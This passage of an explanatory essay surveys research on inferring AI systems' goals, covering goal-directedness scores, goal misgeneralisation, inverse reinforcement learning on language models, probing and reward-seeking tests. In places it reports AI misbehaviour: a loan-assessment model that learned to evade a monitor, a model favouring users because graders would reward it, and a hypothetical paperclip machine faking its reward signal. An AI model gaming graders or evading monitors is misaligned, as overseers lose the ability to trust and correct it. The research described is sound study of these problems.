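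This test addresses the strong form of the premise more directly than a predictive success score does, because it changes whether the action is needed and checks whether the behaviour changes as a result. If someone charged the cleaning robot before it reached the kitchen door and it still turned left, charging would not be its reason for turning.

However, guaranteeing an outcome can change other things too. Ward and colleagues found that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. On a simple reading of the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the mention of C-4 may have helped it recognise what the instructions were for, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. The test gives the right answer only if the researchers' model of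 the situation matches the system's, and if the added sentence affects only the outcome they meant to guarantee.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists similar conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal. The observer must be able to design new environments and observe everything relevant, and the agent must maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

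### Does a score describe the system or the model?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of its examples are variations on one about a mouse from MacDermott and colleagues.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a policy for getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts every agent as goal-directed towards anything the agent cannot influence.

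MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score is zero in such cases. If a system's decisions cannot affect a utility function, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them chooses every option equally often. The model's predictions are then no better than chance. The same reasoning also applies to a stone that cannot move and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, as long as the utility function depends only on where they end up. The objection that the definition is too permissive therefore fails.

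Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the *highest* possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. The measure therefore can't distinguish a hungry mouse searching every corner of the empty grid from a sleeping one, since both score zero for getting cheese. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole would score zero for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not a lack of goal-directedness itself. To tell the two mice apart, a researcher would have to test them in grids that contain cheese, or consider what the mice believe about the empty one.

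A second objection concerns how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. The cliff experiment supports their argument, since a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares scored higher than the actual reward. Researchers can distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with other food or feeding the mouse first, but they can always think of a more detailed goal that their experiments have not tested.

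The third objection involves two mice that can each smell the cheese and respond to the other's choices. Their decisions form a loop, which the causal diagrams used by MacDermott and colleagues cannot contain. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they require assumptions about how the mice reason about each other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A researcher could instead hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment, but the resulting score might not apply once the first mouse changed its behaviour. This is a serious practical limit on measuring goals in AI systems that interact with people or with each other, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

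Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They think this follows from Dennett's approach, in which several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe their score as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables. A score means little unless the researcher also reports the variables, the utility functions and the environment.

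However, whether the mouse would turn right if the cheese were on the right does not depend on the observer's choice of model. If one interpretation predicts that it would and another predicts that it wouldn't, they cannot both be correct. The observer can choose freely only between goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations, without trying to define their goals. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour directly. But they acknowledge that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations did not include. Predicting a system's behaviour in those cases still requires some view of what that behaviour depends on.

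### Measuring control and signs of intention

Two proposals from 2026 measure agency in other ways. *Active Inference* uses a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what it will observe, and chooses actions it expects to lead to preferred observations or useful information. The paper measures agency by "empowerment", the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. This is roughly how much control the agent has over what happens next.

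In the example, a simulated maze has cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At first, left and right are equally likely to lead to cheese, so they count as a single option. Visiting the cue is the second, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes left or right immediately, it is trapped and has 0 bits. If it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

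These numbers measure what the agent could control, whether or not it uses that control to pursue anything, so they test neither form of the teleological premise. The theory assumes the strong form, because "rationality is guaranteed" given the agent's model of the world, and any strange behaviour must come from false beliefs, unusual preferences or mistakes in that model. This assumption is reasonable for the simulated agent, which the researchers built to choose actions this way, but it is the one that needs testing for an unfamiliar system. Empowerment also depends on how researchers describe the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, every action leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

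In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test for deciding how much human oversight a system needs. Evaluators score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels of "functional intentionality"; the researchers explicitly make no claim about consciousness. To score purpose, evaluators check whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Keeping the goal under these conditions is better evidence that behaviour is organised towards an outcome than success under normal conditions.

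Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the test, and they warn that systems might behave differently during an evaluation. The test's lowest score for purpose means "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive," according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure such systems. But a system can represent a goal internally and still behave purely reactively, and AlphaGo's reactive component shows that a system can play to win without looking ahead. Averaging the scores can also hide a low score for purpose, the property that matters most here. A system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, which would put it in the second-highest level of intentionality.

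## Do training history and internal structure show which goal a system has?

Evaluators who score a system's purpose look at what it does. The philosopher Larry Wright thought that whether behaviour has a goal depends on why it occurs. In his 1976 analysis, which Trusted (1987) sets out in *Teleological Explanations*, a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. Koons (1998) credits Charles Taylor with the same account.

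The first condition is close to the weak form of the teleological premise, and the second is the strong form. The stone rolling downhill meets only the first. The second condition is about causes, so a good fit between a goal and past behaviour cannot establish it. For example, a goal fitted the behaviour of Orseau and colleagues' triangle well, although the triangle had no goal.

Wright's "because" may cover too many kinds of cause. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls an objection that Christopher Boorse made to Wright's similar analysis of functions. If a hose leaks gas that poisons everyone who comes to mend it, the leak will persist because it poisons people, but that does not seem to be its function. Anyone who applies Wright's idea to machines therefore has to say which kinds of cause count.

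### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that measures of how concisely a goal describes behaviour can mistake such a rock for an agent, because those measures depend only on what the system actually does.

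Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and on the left otherwise. A causal graph has three nodes, with one arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

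Researchers can change each link and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If they put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time, because choosing left will usually take it to the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right would not respond to either change.

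Two further tests show what the mouse values for its own sake. In the first, the researchers hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice. If it still adjusts to end up on the right, it values being there. In the second, the researchers make the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position. A mouse that chooses in order to get cheese should then stop responding to changes in the cheese's location. These tests can distinguish means from ends, which MacDermott and colleagues' score could not do for Miriam's vaccination.

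Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct graph, but only under the strong assumptions that researchers can change every link at will and that the agent responds optimally to every change. The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they left the cheese out of the graph, they would conclude that the mouse valued its position as an end in itself.

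By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies learned by reinforcement. Once developers freeze a policy, it no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, although retraining would produce a different one.

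Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It is less useful for predicting what the finished system will do. If developers retrained the cleaning robot with its charger on the right, it would learn to turn right, but that does not tell its current owner what the robot will do if the charger is moved.

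### Selection for later effects

Butlin looks for the relevant cause in a system's past. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action and the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Red pellets put the bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks at one, finds it tasty and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the state came to cause it partly by being correlated with red pellets.

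Butlin objects that this theory also implies that AlexNet is an agent, though it does not seem to be pursuing anything. AlexNet is a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, an algorithm compared its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusted the network to reduce the error. Some pattern of activity in the network came to cause the answer "panda" because that pattern was correlated with pictures of pandas.

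AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward, and each action affects the next situation. Butlin argues that reinforcement learners have goals because of this difference. His example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score.

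Such a program can learn to value an action that earns no immediate reward. Suppose that taking a key earns nothing but lets the player open a door worth 10 points, while taking a coin instead earns 1 point and ends the game. The program keeps an estimate of each action's value, initially zero. After each action, it adds the reward to γ (here 0.9) times its estimate for the best next action, then moves its old estimate part of the way (here half) towards that total. The first time the program opens the door, its estimate for doing so rises from 0 to 5. The next time it takes the key, the total is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for taking the key rises to 2.25, which is already more than the coin is worth. The program will come to take the key because doing so leads to the door, as Wright's second condition requires.

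On this account, AlexNet, like the heart, has a selected function but not a goal. A whole system has a goal if its learning favours outputs that contribute to greater reward over a series of interactions. Butlin thinks a system trained this way still has a goal after developers switch off its learning, because the training still explains its outputs. Kenton and colleagues would usually say that such a system is no longer an agent.

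The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", and Butlin says he is not trying to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Psychologists often draw that distinction by making an outcome less rewarding or moving it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes experimenters moving the water in a rat's maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old location, that is evidence that it represents the water as a goal. If its training rewarded it for reaching the charger, the cleaning robot could have a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail this test.

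Butlin's account can also distinguish between systems that behave identically. Developers could record what a reinforcement learner does in every state of a game, then use supervised learning to train a copy that does the same. Butlin denies that the copy has a goal. The reinforcement learner's actions are in the recordings because they led to reward, but the copy's training depended only on whether its outputs matched the recordings. If Butlin is right, even a complete record of behaviour would not show whether a system has a goal.

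This difference does not matter for predicting the two systems' behaviour if the copy is exact. But if the recordings leave out some states, the copy's training gave it no feedback about what leads to reward in those states, so it may behave differently from the original there.

### Language models trained in both ways

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. During this stage, the model's predictions do not affect the text it receives next. Butlin therefore concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even when people use it to write and each word it produces becomes part of its input. Such a model is like the copy of the game player. Many of the people who wrote its training text were trying to persuade or sell, but the model's training rewarded it only for predicting their words.

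Developers often then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, made InstructGPT by further training the language model GPT-3 to give responses people liked. Butlin says a system can produce words for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it has a way to evaluate sequences of outputs.

Whether training on single responses meets these requirements depends on what counts as an output. If each word is an output, the training meets them, because each word affects the input for the next and the reward depends on the whole sequence. If the entire response is one output, the training is more like repeatedly choosing between slot machines, where one choice does not affect the situation for the next. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. Training that rewards a model for completing a task with many steps,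 such as running a program, reading the error message and trying again, meets the requirements either way.

Butlin's account also allows a model to produce some outputs for their effects and others because people write that way. If a model writes that it does not want anyone to switch it off, it may only be continuing a familiar kind of story. Evidence that reinforcement had favoured such statements because of their effects would be a better reason to attribute a goal than the statement itself.

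### The frog and the paperclip machine

Even if developers know that training selected a behaviour for its effects, they may not know which effect the system is pursuing. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses an old philosophical example of a frog that snaps at any small dark patch that moves across its visual field. One day it swallows a small metal ball. The frog made a mistake if it was trying to catch a fly, but it succeeded if it was trying to catch a small dark moving thing.

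The frog's evolutionary history does not show which goal it has. If nearly all the small dark things that flew past its ancestors were flies, then ancestors that snapped at small dark things were also snapping at flies. The same history fits "food" and "something that helps the frog reproduce" as well. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes a related point about functions. If a behaviour's first effect leads to a second that helps the animal survive, then both effects helped it survive. Biologists who call one of them "the" function are partly following a convention.

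An animal can also steer by something other than the benefit that evolution selected for. Wright's example was plankton that swim up and down each day, which he thought kept the light around them roughly constant. He believed the function of this behaviour was to maintain their oxygen supply, but Okasha says it is more likely something like avoiding predators. The plankton respond mainly to light, so someone who knew only the function might wrongly expect them to ignore a lamp when no predators were nearby.

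Petersen raises the same problem for a machine that is rewarded whenever its camera shows huge piles of paperclips. Its goal might be to make paperclips or to receive images of them. Either goal would lead it to make paperclips until it discovered that it could tape a photograph over the camera. The designers' intention, the paperclips and the digital image all help cause the reward, and the reward signal does not show which of them the machine is pursuing.

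Petersen is sympathetic to Dennett's view that there may be no exact fact about what the frog is trying to catch, but that a more sophisticated frog would leave fewer possibilities. If the frog also needed to sense warmth before snapping, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain its behaviour. If it left for another pond when metal balls replaced the flies, it would more plausibly be after flies. Petersen similarly suggests giving the paperclip machine several rewards, for the sight of paperclips, the feel of wire coming in and the sound of clips landing on a pile, so that a photograph of paperclips would not be enough.

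This makes cheating harder but may not prevent it, since a capable machine could fake all the signals. Petersen mentions a related objection from Dretske about perception. If an animal detects flies by a fixed list of signals, someone can always say that it detects "this signal or that one" rather than flies. Dretske thought this objection fails if the animal can learn new ways to detect flies. Petersen also warns that humans evolved several rewards that promote reproduction but have found ways to enjoy some of them without reproducing.

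### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately produced a similar ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had never required it to choose between colour and shape. Excluding cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

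Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Their agent, for example, could still find its way around a maze. They knew exactly what they had rewarded, but they needed a new test to find out whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

A success rate can hide this problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports training an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the video game that Ward and colleagues used, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent went right past coins it could have collected, and its small advantage over the baseline may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

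The observer still has to decide which wrong goal the agent has. The goal might be to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish these possibilities, and the results favoured moving right.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that ordinary training can permit an agent to learn the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in mazes, where the best possible score is 1 and the worst is 0, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to that corner scores, on average, at most 0.01 points less per maze than one that always finds the cheese. If training can end with any policy within 0.02 points of the best, it can end with this one. In new mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere,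 the agent will usually miss it.

As a remedy, they propose training the agent on whichever mazes make it fall furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese will then face many mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more reliable than ordinary training, although some agents still learned the wrong goal. The remedy works only if developers can generate such mazes and reward the agent correctly in them.

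The theorem shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that it will. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the rightmost 20%. Training history is therefore better evidence of a goal when it includes cases that distinguish that goal from the alternatives.

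### Looking for a stored goal

An observer who had watched the maze agent only in training could have predicted its behaviour well by assuming that it wanted yellow lines. Rohin Shah raised this kind of problem in a discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). The essay, by jbkjr, follows Dennett in arguing that people should ask how useful it is to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it really is one. Shah replied that arguments about the dangers of AI concern what systems will do in situations that nobody has observed. An intentional description that fits past behaviour does not explain why it should still fit in those situations.

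According to Shah, people need other evidence to justify such predictions, for example details of how the system works, trends across many systems, or knowledge of which solutions its training tends to favour. jbkjr replied that people could also require an intentional description to predict behaviour in new situations, but accepted that they would need further assumptions about the system to expect the description to succeed. Shah agreed. Langosco and colleagues offer some evidence about what training favours. They expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler to recognise or that provide rewards more often. This helps developers guess which mistakes are likely, but not which one a particular agent has made.

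Examining the system itself might provide more specific evidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes that a system is internally goal-directed if researchers can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for it. The system's behaviour may not reveal whether it has these parts, because a program that solves mazes might search through the possible paths or just follow good rules of thumb. The proposal leaves open whether every system that reliably achieves complicated goals in varied environments will have these parts.

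*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* recommends tests that intervene on a system to distinguish an apparent goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. Intervention is important because a system may contain information that it does not use. Suppose researchers find a record of the charger's position in the cleaning robot's memory and change it. The record helps to control the robot's behaviour if the robot then drives to the new position, but not if it still turns left. Some researchers have begun to look for such information in language models, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines this search with behavioural tests.

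Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can identify goals from a system's internal structure, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

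The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The small networks learned through supervised learning to classify data, so by Butlin's standard they had functions but no goals. The weights also determine everything a network does. If the networks gave different answers on the two tasks, the weights contained the relevant information, even though these classifiers could not extract it. Researchers might have found it by running the networks on examples from each task.

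Two of their other arguments are more persuasive. They cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain activity tracked the animals' *progress* through a task, and they conclude that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A researcher who found "yellow" stored in its brain would have found what guides its search, but would still face the frog problem of deciding whether its goal was cheese or yellow things.

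Different parts of a system may also have learned different goals. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the component that chose actions had learned to move right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the second component could therefore have been wrong about where the agent would go.

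## What has been learned by inferring the objectives of language models?

People who study animals can often avoid the trade-off between beliefs and goals because they have a good idea of what animals want. Most of what a dog does serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. If a dog digs under a tree, an observer can guess that it wants food and conclude that it thinks there is something to eat there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that nobody has such a list of drives for language models. One candidate is a drive to reduce training loss, the measure of error that the model's training minimised. They compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

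A language model's beliefs are uncertain too. A few sentences in the prompt can change what it treats as true or lead it to play a role. In a conversation it also does little except produce text, so an observer cannot check its words against its other actions. An observer can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two, but with a language model the observer knows only the actions.

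There may also be no goal behind a behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications and then assess them. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to get round the monitor, or it may have acquired only a disposition, a tendency to respond to certain inputs in a certain way whether or not the response achieves anything. The two explanations predict the same summaries until something changes, for instance if the model learns that the monitor now also penalises critical language.

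This question arises even for people who doubt that language models have minds. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the performance of current systems can support "as-if" descriptions of goals, and treat stronger claims about intentionality as a separate question. But attributing an as-if goal to a model can lead to different predictions than attributing a disposition to it, so an observer still has to choose between them.

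A model's beliefs may be easier to measure than its objectives. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model acts as if it holds beliefs. If it does, a single number for how probable it considers something should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many different questions about the same case. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. The test covers only a narrow range of decision problems and does not determine what the models want.

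### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

Researchers can test inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by training a model on a reward function they chose, then trying to use it to recover that function. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the original ones, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. The function was a weighted sum of numbers from the model's internal representation of the text.

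The recovered functions correctly classified 84.2% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. These figures are less impressive than they seem. The pairs already separated toxic from non-toxic text, so a program that learned to tell them apart would have learned something about toxicity whatever the training had rewarded. But accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the smaller model's original training had gone badly, so the result did depend on what the model had learned.

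Many different reward functions fitted equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. A single classifier had supplied the reward, so this variety came from the method of inference and not from disagreement among people. Joselowitz and colleagues, however, consider it a strength because they think the functions might reflect different human preferences.

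Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept track of this ambiguity by using a Bayesian method similar to Ramachandran and Amir's. They worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared a text o⁺ from the trained model with a text o⁻ from the original model, and assumed that

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))).

Here α has the same role as β in the corridor example. The method counts whatever the trained model writes as preferred, although no one chose between the two texts. Bou and colleagues also fixed α in advance, which avoids the problem of separating an agent's reliability from the strength of its preferences but does not solve it.

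They divided the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The range of plausible reward functions narrowed every time. This is weak evidence that they had found the right one, because more data usually narrows the range even when the assumptions about choice are wrong. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training examples. They take this as a sign that the method can recognise unfamiliar text, but much of the correlation follows from calculating the reward as a weighted sum. If the weights are uncertain, the total becomes more uncertain as the numbers they multiply get larger.

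In a second experiment, the known objective was helpfulness. The recovered reward ranked pairs of texts correctly 72.5% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

A more demanding test was to retrain the original model on the inferred toxicity reward. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. This is better evidence than the ranking scores because the retrained model produced new text that could expose errors in the inferred reward, as it did after the first round.

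Both studies assume that what the trained model writes is a good means to a high reward, which is the weak form of the teleological premise. The training made this roughly true. If the models had acquired only a disposition to avoid rude words, the researchers would have recovered the same reward, because the training had selected for avoiding toxicity. The experiments by Bou and colleagues support the conclusion that IRL can describe how training changed a model's text, and they required a copy of the model from before the training. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's framing, which presents the method as a way to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve".

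### Stating the goal in the prompt

Researchers can also tell the model what its goal is and see how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that does not make full use of its abilities. They defined goal-directedness towards a given goal as

(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

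The random result is what the model would get by choosing actions at random, and the achievable result is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore get the maximum score of 1 by doing as well as it can.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but a measurement is typically off by 10%, or 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging 16 measurements of that block reduces the typical error to 0.2 centimetres. To estimate the achievable result, the researchers had the model find the height of one block as a separate task, then simulated which blocks it would choose for the tower if it made errors of the same size. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If the achievable result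 is 17.4 centimetres and the model's towers average 16.8, the model gains 1.8 centimetres over random choice out of an achievable 2.4, for a score of 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence about them, but the method would still apply.

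A model could be more capable than others without being more goal-directed. GPT-4o built towers to a given plan almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the plan. The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score measures something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

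A low goal-directedness score may mean that the model is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. The researchers measured only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, so they could not identify any other goal.

A model with no goals could also get a low score, for example if it habitually measured everything once and moved on. Even a large number of measurements may be a habit, since some of the weaker models kept repeating the same action in a loop. Researchers could test for habit by making the measurements less accurate. A model that was trying to build a tall tower would then have a reason to take more of them, while a model measuring out of habit would take the same number.

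### Reading beliefs from inside the model

A model that fails to achieve a stated goal may also be acting sensibly on a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* investigates this possibility with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model receives a maze drawn in text characters and moves towards a goal square one step at a time.

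The researchers first looked at behaviour alone. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly affect the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A disposition to move towards keys would explain these detours just as well as the model placing some value on keys, which an observer using IRL might infer.

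Next, the researchers used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the maze as the model represented it. Probes are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The researchers then worked out the best move on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

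Some of this agreement must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good. The real maze was also a better guide to the model's behaviour than the reconstructed map, with about 87% of its moves optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the map. The researchers think this may be because they used only the most probable position for the model and the goal, and so ignored the model's uncertainty. They also changed the internal activity directly, but this affected the model's moves only when they changed every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. A model may contain information that it does not use, as with the record of the charger's position in the cleaning robot's memory.

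Several of the same researchers then added IRL in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 3,194 decisions by the same model in one maze. They used probes to estimate where the model thought it was, and IRL to estimate how much it valued each position it could move to. Like Ramachandran and Amir, they used an exponential rule, with β set to 1. They then calculated the belief-action gap, which is how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its beliefs.

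Suppose the probes indicate a 75% chance that the model represents its location as square A and a 25% chance that it represents it as square B. Moving up is worth 3 from A and 1 from B, while moving left is worth 1 from A and 3 from B. The expected value of moving up is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, and the expected value of moving left is 1.5. If the model moves left, the gap is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move immediately, and 0.268 when they let it reason first. With reasoning, however, the probe's accuracy at identifying the model's exact square from its internal activity fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The moves therefore became more consistent with the inferred beliefs and values, even though the beliefs seemed to become vaguer.

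The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when guessing would get 25% right. A large gap may therefore mean that the researchers inferred the wrong values, rather than that the model failed to act on the right ones. But the method recovered a much clearer pattern from the moves of a program that always took the best route. This suggests that the low figures reflect something about how the model behaves, and not just the difficulty of applying IRL to this maze.

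Two other findings bear on whether the model has a goal. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway. Its stated goal and reported belief cannot explain this, but a disposition could. Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, and its move followed that reasoning. Changes to its internal activity had much less effect. The model may pursue its goal by reasoning in writing, or it may be disposed to make whatever move its written reasoning points to, in which case it would serve any goal the text described.

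### Setting the model's beliefs

Researchers can try to change a model's beliefs instead of reading them. Once the woman at the fork in the path had read a sign saying where the coffee was, her choice of path revealed whether she wanted coffee or tea. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test whether models aim to satisfy their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during reinforcement learning. A model that aims for the grader's approval and one that aims to do what people intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people intend.

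Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants is risky because the model may suspect a test. In one such case, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. An observer who saw only that choice would have misjudged the model's objective.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented certain claims as fact. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy was trained on documents in which the two styles were swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

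Suppose the first copy uses the first style 90% of the time and the second copy uses it 10% of the time. The difference of 80 percentage points shows that the model follows the grader. A model that followed users would show a difference of −80 points, and one that ignored both would show no difference. Before averaging across tasks, the researchers converted the percentages to log-odds, because behaviour that is already very common or very rare has little room to change in percentage points. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

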